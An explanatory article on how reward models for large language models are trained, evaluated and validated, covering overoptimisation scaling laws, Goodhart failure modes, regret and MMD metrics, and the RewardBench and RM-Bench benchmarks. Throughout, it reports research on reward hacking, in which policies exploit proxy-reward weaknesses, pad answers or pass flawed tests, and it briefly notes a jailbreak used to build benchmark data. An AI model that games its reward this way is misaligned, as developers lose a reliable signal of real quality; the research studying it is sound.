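# Reward-model reliability metrics for large language models and how they are validated

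## What a reward model does and what it means for one to be reliable

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to represent how good people would judge the response to be. Developers of large language models use these scores to choose among responses and to train models to write higher-scoring ones. The practice spread with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. People judge a sample of a model's outputs, the developer fits a reward model to those judgments, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher.

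A reward model grades a language model's responses in place of people, who are too slow. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, describes four weeks of reinforcement learning with over 100 million sampled attempts, more than any workforce could grade by hand. The reward model's grades can be wrong. It is reliable to the extent that the responses it scores highly are good, including after someone has optimised a language model to score highly, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

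### Training from comparisons

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into one number for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of how reward models go wrong, describes the usual conversion, in which the builder replaces that layer with one that produces a single number. If x is the prompt, y the response and h the internal state at the response's last token, the score is r(x, y) = w · h, where w is a list of weights that training adjusts along with the rest of the network.

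The training data are usually comparisons, in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A grade out of ten would give more information per answer, but Casper and colleagues report that grading takes more mental effort than comparing and that annotators' grades are less consistent with one another.

To get from choices to scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ depend only on the difference between their scores:

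P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose that the two responses score 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person would choose the first response is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82. In training, the loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. It is about 0.20 if the annotator chose the first response and about 1.70 if the annotator chose the second. Lowering the total loss over many thousands of pairs raises the scores of chosen responses relative to those of rejected ones.

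Adding 10 to both scores gives 12.0 and 10.5. The difference is still 1.5, so the probability and the loss don't change. The same holds for any constant, and the constant can differ between prompts because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. The data therefore don't determine where zero lies on the scale, and a response that scores 12 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 3 on another. Multiplying the scores, however, does change the probability. Doubling the original scores doubles the gap to 3.0 and raises the probability to about 0.95.

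Comparisons also lose information that training cannot recover. Casper and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who always sees one action as worth 1. A second action is worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise sees it as worth 0. The first action wins 60% of the comparisons, although the second is worth more on average. Annotators also disagree, so a reward model cannot match every label. Casper and colleagues cite three studies in which annotators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time.

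### Choosing responses and training on scores

The language model that produces the responses is called the policy, and the policy as it stood before any optimisation is the reference policy.

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without any retraining. The other use is reinforcement learning, which samples responses from the policy, scores them and changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

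Both move the distribution of responses away from the reference policy. The usual measure of this shift is the KL divergence, which is the average, over responses from the optimised policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the optimised policy and its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-n, *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that needs only n, ln n − (n − 1)/n. The result is about 1.8 nats for best-of-16 and 4.5 for best-of-256, so taking sixteen times as many samples adds about 2.7 nats.

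In reinforcement learning, developers commonly maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets how strongly the objective penalises the new policy for diverging from the reference policy. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which language models trained without this penalty often drifted into nonsensical text that the reward model scored highly.

The free constant in the scores does no harm in either use. Best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt, and in reinforcement learning a constant raises the average score of every possible policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Some algorithms remove the constant. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from Z.ai, describes one that samples several attempts at each problem and subtracts their mean reward from each attempt's reward. The scale of the scores matters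 in reinforcement learning, since doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

Higher scores do not show that the responses are getting better. To check whether they are, an experimenter needs a second standard to treat as the truth, called the gold reward. It may come from human judgment, a program that checks answers, a stronger model acting as judge, or another reward model. Researchers call this source an oracle when it labels sampled responses one at a time. The score being optimised is called the proxy reward. Overoptimisation is the failure in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. It is also called reward hacking when the policy exploits a specific weakness in the proxy.

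### Where learned rewards stand in 2026

Developers no longer rely on learned scores for everything. A rule can check the response if a mathematics problem has a known answer or a program comes with test cases. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names two limits of rules, which are checking whether a proof is correct and checking answers that can be written in many equivalent ways. Helpfulness and good prose are even harder to check with a rule.

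Developers use different kinds of reward model for tasks like these. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing single-number reward models with a generative reward model, a language model that writes out a judgment before giving its score or verdict. The judge works from rubrics (lists of criteria) and is the same network as the policy. The report claims very robust scoring, though a judge that is also the policy might well share its blind spots. *GLM-5* uses both kinds of model alongside its rules. It rates the single-number kind as steadier and more efficient to train on but easier to hack, and the generative kind as harder to hack but noisier. The two kinds can still be trained in similar ways, as *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) trains a generative reward model on preference pairs with a loss much like the one above.

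Some teams already take reliability into account when they plan a training run. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage Amazon recipe that places mathematics and coding with checkable rewards early and RLHF last. The researchers consider the preference reward the most open to gaming, and placing it late exposes the policy to it for less time. They also say that some of their conclusions come from training experience rather than full controlled comparisons. That is a sensible way to run a project, but it doesn't give other teams a number for comparing two reward models.

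### Three things "reliable" can mean

A number would have to measure something definite, and people use "reliable" of reward models in three senses.

One sense of reliability is agreement with people on fixed examples. A tester collects pairs of responses in which one is known to be better, then calculates ranking accuracy as the share of pairs where the reward model scores the better response higher. The well-known benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench work this way, testing whether a reward model ranks a given good response above a given bad one (*ImpossibleRubrics*, 2026).

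Reliability can also mean that agreement holds when the inputs change, such as with new subjects, new phrasings, or responses from a model that the training data did not include. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out that a reward model sees a tiny part of all possible text in training, and that merely rewording a response can change its score considerably.

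Safety under optimisation is the most demanding kind of reliability. Here the inputs change as well, but the change is driven by the reward model's own scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, states that a reward model learns from prompts and responses drawn from one distribution while the optimised policy produces another, and that good prediction on the first does not guarantee good prediction on the second. The reward model needs to be accurate in the regions that optimisation "will actively seek out".

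An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly, except that one in a thousand is a bad response with a quirk that earns it a higher score than any normal response. A random test pair includes such a response about 0.2% of the time, so ranking accuracy is at least 99.8%. With the same reward model, best-of-16 returns a quirky response on about 1.6% of prompts, best-of-256 on about 23% and best-of-1,000 on about 63%. If a reinforcement-learning algorithm finds the quirk, it can train the policy to produce it nearly every time. New test prompts may not expose the fault either if the quirk is just as rare in the responses to them.

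Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, met a real case of the gap while building reward models for software engineering agents, which are language models that repair code over many steps. The gold reward was the result of running tests on the repaired code, so "agreement" here means agreement with tests and not with people. Two early reward models, A and B, looked equally good at picking the best attempt from a pool: selection by A raised the success rate by 4.7% and selection by B by 4.5%. The team then used each one as the reward in reinforcement learning. With A, training improved smoothly. With B it became unstable and eventually collapsed. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two names, but the rest of the account is consistent.)

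Their explanation is that picking a winner uses only the top of the ranking, while reinforcement learning uses every score. B often gave low scores to successful attempts and inflated scores to failed ones, and the selection test could not detect these errors when they left the top pick unchanged. Two other measurements on already sampled attempts did show a difference between A and B. The models' AUCs, the probability that a randomly drawn success scores higher than a randomly drawn failure, differed by 0.095. A was also about three times better calibrated, meaning its scores came closer to the actual rate of success. These results weaken the case, because B did worse on some tests on fixed examples, and a better-chosen test might have revealed the problem in advance.

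### Why a metric, and how to validate one

If what matters is the policy that training produces, one might ask why researchers test reward models on fixed examples instead of training a policy and evaluating it.

Casper and colleagues say developers typically evaluate a reward model by training a policy with it and evaluating that policy, but they call this method "inherently expensive and noisy". The result depends on the learning algorithm, the policy's architecture, the amount of compute and many smaller settings, and nobody knows which of these matter most. Chen and colleagues add that each candidate reward model needs a completed training run with its own tuning, and that one run is not representative and its outcome may not carry over to a different policy. Their most serious point seems to be that developers add the KL penalty and similar devices to protect the policy from a bad reward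 model, so a decent policy may be the result of those protections. The opposite error is just as possible, because a badly tuned run can make a sound reward model look bad.

*EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on generative reward models, compared four training conditions with the same prompts, starting policy and optimisation settings, so that only the reward model differed. Any systematic difference between the resulting policies therefore came from the reward model, though chance still affected each run. The comparison required four training runs, and its result applies to one starting policy trained for 100 steps, so another team with a larger policy and a longer run would have to repeat it.

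A metric computed from scored responses is far cheaper. Chen and colleagues spent $199.30 on GPT-4 labels for the main test set of their proposed metric, RETA, which measures the quality of the responses a reward model scores highest. Anyone can reuse those labels to evaluate another reward model at no further labelling cost. However, one objection from Casper and colleagues still applies: when human approval supplies both the training data and the final evaluation, the errors in the two are correlated. If annotators believe confident wrong answers, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, and a metric that also uses human approval as its gold reward will count that as success.

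Validating a reliability metric means showing that its value, computed before training, predicts the result of optimising a policy against the reward model. A metric that doesn't predict this is not useful, however little compute it takes. To test a metric, researchers compute it for a set of reward models, then optimise the same reference policy against each one under the same settings. They measure the gold reward of the resulting policies and check whether the reward models with better metric values led to better policies. This requires all the training runs that the metric is supposed to let other people skip, and the findings apply to the kind of policy, optimisation and gold reward that the researchers used.

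By this standard, the comparison of A and B is only a reason to investigate further. With only two reward models, any metric on which the better one happens to do better will appear to have predicted the outcome. AUC and calibration both appear to predict it, but so does the selection gain (4.7% versus 4.5%), which Shum and colleagues found inadequate.

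## Overoptimisation and how it is measured

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need to score a policy with the gold reward many times during optimisation, which is too expensive to do with human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead, which let them plot gold reward against the amount of optimisation. Several later studies reuse their design.

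### The synthetic experiment

The gold reward model was a 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, an early language model tuned with RLHF. The team sampled pairs of responses from a policy and labelled the one the gold model scored higher as preferred, without adding noise to the labels. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

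They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. They scored the results with the gold model. In most PPO runs, they set the KL penalty to zero. They shifted the scores so that the reference policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 therefore means the average response is one standard deviation better than the reference policy's average.

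One of their prompts is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a pothole, and the gold model rated the pothole slightly above the sponge, at 0.55. Single prompts jump about like this, and a clean trend appears only in averages over many prompts. (The pothole also suggests that the gold model makes mistakes, and whether a reward model can serve as gold at all is a question for a later section.)

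### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. They found that one formula fits the average gold reward R for best-of-n and another fits it for reinforcement learning:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between reward models and between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain.

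Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β exp(α/β − 1).

For an invented reward model with α = 1 and β = 0.2 under best-of-n, gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 (6.25 nats) and falls back to zero at d = 5 (25 nats). If the model has α = 1 and β = 0.4 under reinforcement learning, gold reward peaks at about 1.8 when d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 (about 20 nats) and returns to zero at about 148 nats.

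To place a best-of-n policy on its curve, the experimenter uses the KL formula from the previous section, which follows from a short argument. For any response, let u be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score below it. The response wins if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1), and any of the n samples could be the winner. Best-of-n therefore makes the response n·u^(n−1) times as likely as it was before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over winning responses. Since ln u averages −1/n among winners, the result is

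KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 1,000, this gives 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. The derivation assumes that no two responses tie, but language models can produce the same response more than once. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) therefore gives the formula as an upper bound, citing a proof by Beirami and colleagues. If a policy always gives the same response, the true KL divergence is zero for every n, because selecting among identical responses doesn't change the distribution.

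The most convincing evidence for the best-of-n law is that it predicted new data well, because a formula with two free constants can fit many curves after the fact. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The new experiment used up to sixty times as many samples, but this raised the maximum d only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

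The reinforcement-learning law has weaker support. The researchers fitted it to the early part of each run and checked that it extrapolated to the later part, but they had already seen such data when they chose the formula. It also implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, where they say it probably doesn't hold. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores under either method.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the general pattern of overoptimisation with openly available models. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. In some experiments they also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. When they used the lowest score from five proxies instead of the score from a single proxy, gold reward under best-of-n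 no longer fell. The five had the same training data and differed only in random seed, so many of the errors that optimisation had exploited were probably specific to one training run.

### The effect of model size and data

Larger proxies did better in Gao and colleagues' experiments. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, and β fell as the proxies grew. The true score therefore peaks later and higher with a larger reward model, and developers can use the fitted trend to estimate the peak for a size that nobody has trained.

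More comparisons also helped, but the improvement was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, while using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially. The team also suspected, on what they call weak evidence, that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, however they had reached that loss. If so, a test on fixed examples, which takes little compute, would be enough to judge reliability.

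Policy size mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The experiments covered only these two sizes.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the peak gold reward grows with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses. If gold rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of 2M responses lies about √(2 ln(2M)) standard deviations above the mean, so even a perfect learner could gain little more than that from the data. Under the same model, a KL budget of K nats can raise the gold reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations, so the budget should grow with ln M.

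To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they recorded the peak average gold reward over values of n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. But ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, and the two formulas could be distinguished statistically only with the larger proxies. Under either formula, returns diminish fast. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human labels or by training a policy. Their second optimisation method, like best-of-n, works on responses already sampled from the reference policy.

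### Why KL divergence cannot compare the two methods

Gao and colleagues found that a safe limit on KL divergence for one optimisation method does not carry over to another, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and far more before gold reward starts to fall. In best-of-n, the divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In their PPO runs, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

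KL divergence counts every change in the policy, including changes that don't affect the reward. Suppose that a reference policy opens half its answers with "Sure", and training makes it do so every time. This adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, even if it has no effect on any reward model's score. Ten independent changes of this kind add 6.9 nats, which is more than the KL divergence of best-of-1,000 sampling. However, a small, well-targeted change can alter the reward a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

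The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, but their curves still differ. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, then reached a higher peak in gold reward.

The KL penalty has protected against overoptimisation less than intended. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it raised the proxy reward reached at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward. Its effect on the gold reward was similar to that of stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Coste and colleagues found that a KL penalty prevented overoptimisation of a single reward model only when it was large enough to reduce performance significantly.

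### Why gold reward falls

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of several ways this can happen, only some of which make performance on the intended objective fall.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. Suppose that the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with mean zero. Then the expected gold score of a response with proxy score s is

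E[gold | proxy = s] = s × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the gold scores have variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, the expected gold score is 0.8 times the proxy score. A proxy score of 2 gives an expected gold score of 1.6, and a proxy score of 3 gives 2.4. Selecting for high proxy scores partly selects for positive noise, so the expected gold score is lower than the proxy score, but it keeps rising as the proxy score rises. Noise of this kind therefore cannot explain the falls in gold score that the experiments found.

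Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the policy towards responses unlike those in the training data, where the proxy no longer tracks quality. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra text has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues expect this mechanism to account for most of the β term, and they interpret the lower β of larger reward models as greater robustness. This is an interpretation of the fitted constants that they did not test separately.

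In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the laws might break down for models that could.

Noise can also make gold reward fall even when it doesn't depend on the response, if it is sometimes enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. With such errors, nearly all responses with a very high proxy score have that score because of a huge error, not because of their quality. As the proxy-score threshold rises, the average gold reward of the responses above it returns to the reference policy's average. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty raises gold reward without limit, assuming that quality itself has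 no ceiling.

Heavy-tailed errors in the reward model also make the KL penalty ineffective. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time raises its average proxy reward by about 10 points, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.08 nats.

Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of this in two open reward models. The scores of sampled text looked mostly light-tailed, though one result on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. If a model produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time, its KL divergence would rise by about 13 nats and its average score by less than 0.03 points. This is mildly reassuring about those two models. However, they measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors,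 and they think real errors are probably not independent of quality.

Wahi summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which gold reward can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The best-of-n law with positive constants allows only the first of these shapes.

### What a reliability metric could be asked to predict

The most direct target is the gold reward at a fixed amount of optimisation. Another is the peak, the highest gold reward the policy reaches. These two targets can rank reward models differently. In an invented example using best-of-n, reward model C has α = 1.2 and β = 0.3, so its gold reward rises quickly and peaks early, while reward model D has α = 0.6 and β = 0.08. Their proxy rewards rise as 1.3d and 1.4d respectively.

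| KL (nats) | Approximate n | Gold, C | Gold, D | Proxy, C | Proxy, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 150 | 1.20 | 0.88 | 2.60 | 2.80 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 3.90 | 4.20 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.12 | 5.20 | 5.60 |

C has the higher peak, at 1.20 against about 1.13 for D. C also gives the better policy at 4 nats, but D does at 9 nats. A metric that predicted the peak perfectly would therefore lead a team that optimises to 9 nats to choose the wrong reward model. Predicting the peak is more useful for a team that can check gold reward during the run and stop in time. Other teams need to know the gold reward at the point where they will stop.

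The proxy–gold gap is the difference between the two rewards, and it gives yet another ordering. At 9 nats it is 3.00 for C and 3.12 for D, so C looks more reliable even though D gives the better policy. Wahi points out that the gap also depends on the proxy's units and zero point. A reward model that returned twice the gold score would rank every response correctly, yet its gap would widen as the policy improved. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies for this reason. Wahi recommends reporting the change in the gap since the start of optimisation, along with both rewards separately.

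The gap between proxy and gold reward can widen even when the policy gets only slightly worse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on medical questions with rubric scores as the reward. Gold reward peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy kept rising to 72% and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. Subtracting the final gap from the proxy gives a final gold reward of about 28%, so the fall of roughly 3 points accounts for only a small part of the 15-point widening. In a second run, on science questions, gold reward fell much further, by 22 points from its peak.

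Policy regret measures how much gold reward a developer lost by optimising the proxy instead of the gold reward itself. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, define it for a KL budget λ as

regret = (J_max − J(π)) / (J_max − J_min),

where J(π) is the average gold reward of the optimised policy π, and J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest averages that any policy could reach within the budget. Regret is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. If gold scores are normally distributed with variance 1, the limits at 9 nats are √18 and −√18, or about ±4.24. C then has a regret of 0.39 and D has a regret of 0.37.

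For a fixed gold reward, reference policy and budget, regret ranks reward models exactly as final gold reward does. Because the units cancel in regret, researchers can also compare results obtained with different gold rewards. However, nobody knows the best possible policy, and hitting an exact KL divergence is difficult. Wen and colleagues therefore estimate regret with a normalised drop ratio, which uses a policy optimised directly on the gold reward as the benchmark.

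All these quantities rest on averages. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, argue that averages miss disagreements among the highest-scoring responses, which affect optimisation most. They compare the whole distribution of proxy scores with the whole distribution of gold scores. First they standardise both sets to mean zero and variance one, which removes differences in units and zero point. Then they calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistical measure of the distance between two samples:

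MMD² = average k(p, p′) + average k(g, g′) − 2 × average k(p, g).

Here p and p′ are two different proxy scores, g and g′ are two different gold scores, and k is a similarity measure that is 1 for equal scores and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. If the two distributions match, a proxy score and a gold score are on average as similar as two scores from the same set, so the expected result is zero.

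Wolf and colleagues computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between proxy and gold rewards every 300 PPO steps on 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran four rounds of RLHF, each with fresh comparisons and a new reward model. When they trained each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarted the policy each time, the average gap between proxy and gold rewards shrank from round to round. In each round, the MMD fell at first but rose again at high KL divergence, fastest in the first round, a disagreement that the averages did not fully show.

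A low value of the measure does not on its own show that a reward model is reliable. The measure covers all the scores, so a large disagreement confined to a few top responses may barely change it. It also ignores which response received which score. If gold scores are spread symmetrically around their mean, a reward model that ranks the responses in reverse order can have the same standardised distribution, with an expected MMD² of zero.

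### Tracking the gap during training

Some recent work watches for overoptimisation while training is still going on. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no legal questions, using a deliberately poor hand-written proxy that counted citations, legal jargon and words. They logged correctness alongside it without rewarding it. From the two records they calculated a rolling correlation and a "Regret Gap":

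Regret Gap = gain in proxy reward − a × gain in true reward.

They estimate the constant a from the first tenth of training, when they assume the two rewards still move together. Despite its name, the quantity is the rescaled gap between proxy and gold rewards, not policy regret.

By the end of training, the correlation was −0.02 and the Regret Gap was about 1.1, so the proxy had risen without a matching improvement in correctness. Accuracy on a separate test set fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because the model stopped answering in the required form. Its responses had grown to fill the length limit, leaving no room for the final line.

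The true reward in the log barely reflected this collapse. Sahoo and Shenk gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, the model answered 50% of the test set correctly and 40% wrongly, for an average reward of 0.10. Afterwards it answered about 7% correctly and 4% wrongly, for an average of about 0.03. A tracking measure is only as informative as the gold reward it uses, and this reward gave nearly the same score to a model that rarely answers as to one that guesses. The method also needs a gold reward for every logged response, which is seldom available when developers have to rely on a learned reward model.

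Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, look instead for early signs of reward hacking in the policy. They trained models on programming tasks with tests that a wrong program could pass. During training, they measured how well the models could judge whether a solution was correct, predict whether the tests would accept it, and reason about cases where the two differed. These abilities appeared before sustained reward hacking did. A score based on direct questions about them forecast when hacking would begin and how severe it would be, even while visible hacking was still rare. The finding is also relevant to Gao and colleagues' warning about adversarial policies, because a model that can predict the proxy's mistakes has part of what it needs to exploit them. However, a developer choosing between reward models can obtain the score only after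 starting to train a policy against each one.

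## Ranking accuracy and what a low error rate guarantees

When developers release a reward model, the number they usually publish is its ranking accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the better response gets the higher score:

accuracy = (comparisons with r(x, better) > r(x, worse)) / (all comparisons)

Random scores give a ranking accuracy of 50%. The preferred response must score strictly higher than the rejected one, so ties count as errors, and a reward model that gave every response the same score would get 0%.

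Some tests compare one preferred response with several others. The reward model succeeds only if it scores the preferred response above all the others, so with k responses per prompt, random scoring succeeds 1/k of the time. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses one correct response and three wrong ones, so chance accuracy is 25%.

A reward model's accuracy can change with the number of wrong responses it must rank below the correct one. Suppose a model scores the correct response above a wrong one in 90% of pairs. If each prompt has three wrong responses and the model must score the correct one above all of them, its accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It is 70% if no prompt has more than one error, and 90% if the errors all fall on the same prompts. A drop of up to 20 points between the two formats therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the questions are harder.

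### How RewardBench builds its comparisons

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, assembled 2,985 comparisons in four sections, largely from existing datasets.

| Section | Comparisons | Sources | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | AlpacaEval, MT-Bench | From a stronger model, or with a high rating | From a weaker model, or with a low rating |
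| Chat Hard | 456 | MT-Bench, LLMBar | Follows the instruction | Often looks good but answers a slightly different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | XSTest, Do-Not-Answer, new refusal data | Refuses a dangerous request, or answers a harmless one | Complies with the dangerous request, or refuses the harmless one |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | PRM800K, HumanEvalPack | Correct solution or program | Wrong solution or program with a bug |

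The way the team made each pair determines most labels. In one group of chat comparisons, for example, the preferred response comes from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. People then verified the choices.

Lambert and colleagues wanted each preference in RewardBench to have a definite reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the rejected response. A good reward model should therefore, in principle, get every comparison right, whereas disagreement among annotators limits accuracy on older sets of human preferences to between 60% and 70%. Because of this choice, the benchmark barely tests matters of taste, on which people disagree.

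The original overall score also included those older preference sets as a fifth part, at half weight. The leader in 2024, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored (96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0.

### How RM-Bench separates style from substance

If a strong model writes the better response and a weak model writes the worse one, a reward model can rank them correctly by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three answers about Schrödinger's cat. An 8-billion-parameter reward model gave the correct answer, which mentions quantum superposition, a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

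For RM-Bench, the team therefore used one model, GPT-4o, to write nearly all the right and wrong responses. The method depended on the subject:

- For chat, they took factual questions from AlpacaEval and had GPT-4o answer them. They then used a jailbreak, a prompt that overrides a model's usual restrictions, to insert factual errors. Human annotators checked both versions.
- For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers to each problem and kept a correct one and an incorrect one. Known answers and unit tests supplied the labels.
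- For safety, the right response to a harmful request is a refusal, and the right response to a request that only sounds harmful is an answer. The harmful responses came from a different model, one without the usual safeguards.

This produced 1,327 prompts. GPT-4o then rewrote each response so that it existed in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and so on). Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt, which Liu and colleagues arrange in a 3 × 3 grid:

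| | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right: detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right: detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model that ignored content and always preferred the more elaborate response would score 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in Liu and colleagues' evaluation, scored 89.0%, 74.7% and 46.6%, averaging 70.1%. Its Hard score is worse than random guessing, as they note, but too high for a model that judged only by style. More likely, its preferences for correct content and for elaborate style roughly cancelled out. Style had more influence in mathematics and code, where its Hard accuracy was 28.4% and 30.7%.

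Average accuracy does not show the direction of a reward model's style bias. Two other models in the same evaluation, BTRM-Qwen2-7B and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, averaged 64.9% and 64.8%. BTRM-Qwen2-7B scored 90.7% on Easy and 34.5% on Hard, which shows a strong preference for elaborate responses. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, which shows a mild preference for plainer ones. Policies trained on these two models would probably drift towards different styles.

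For the same reason, an improvement can barely change the average. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a method for removing bias raised a reward model's Hard accuracy from 42.4% to 52.6%. Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 82.0%, as one would expect if the model relied less on style, and the average rose by only 1.7 points.

### Saturation and what replaced RewardBench

By 2025, the best RewardBench scores were close to the maximum. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 97.8% for its best model. The 2024 leader scored 89.0, but the two figures aren't exactly comparable, since later papers commonly describe RewardBench as having only the four main sections. On those four, the 2024 leader averaged 90.8.

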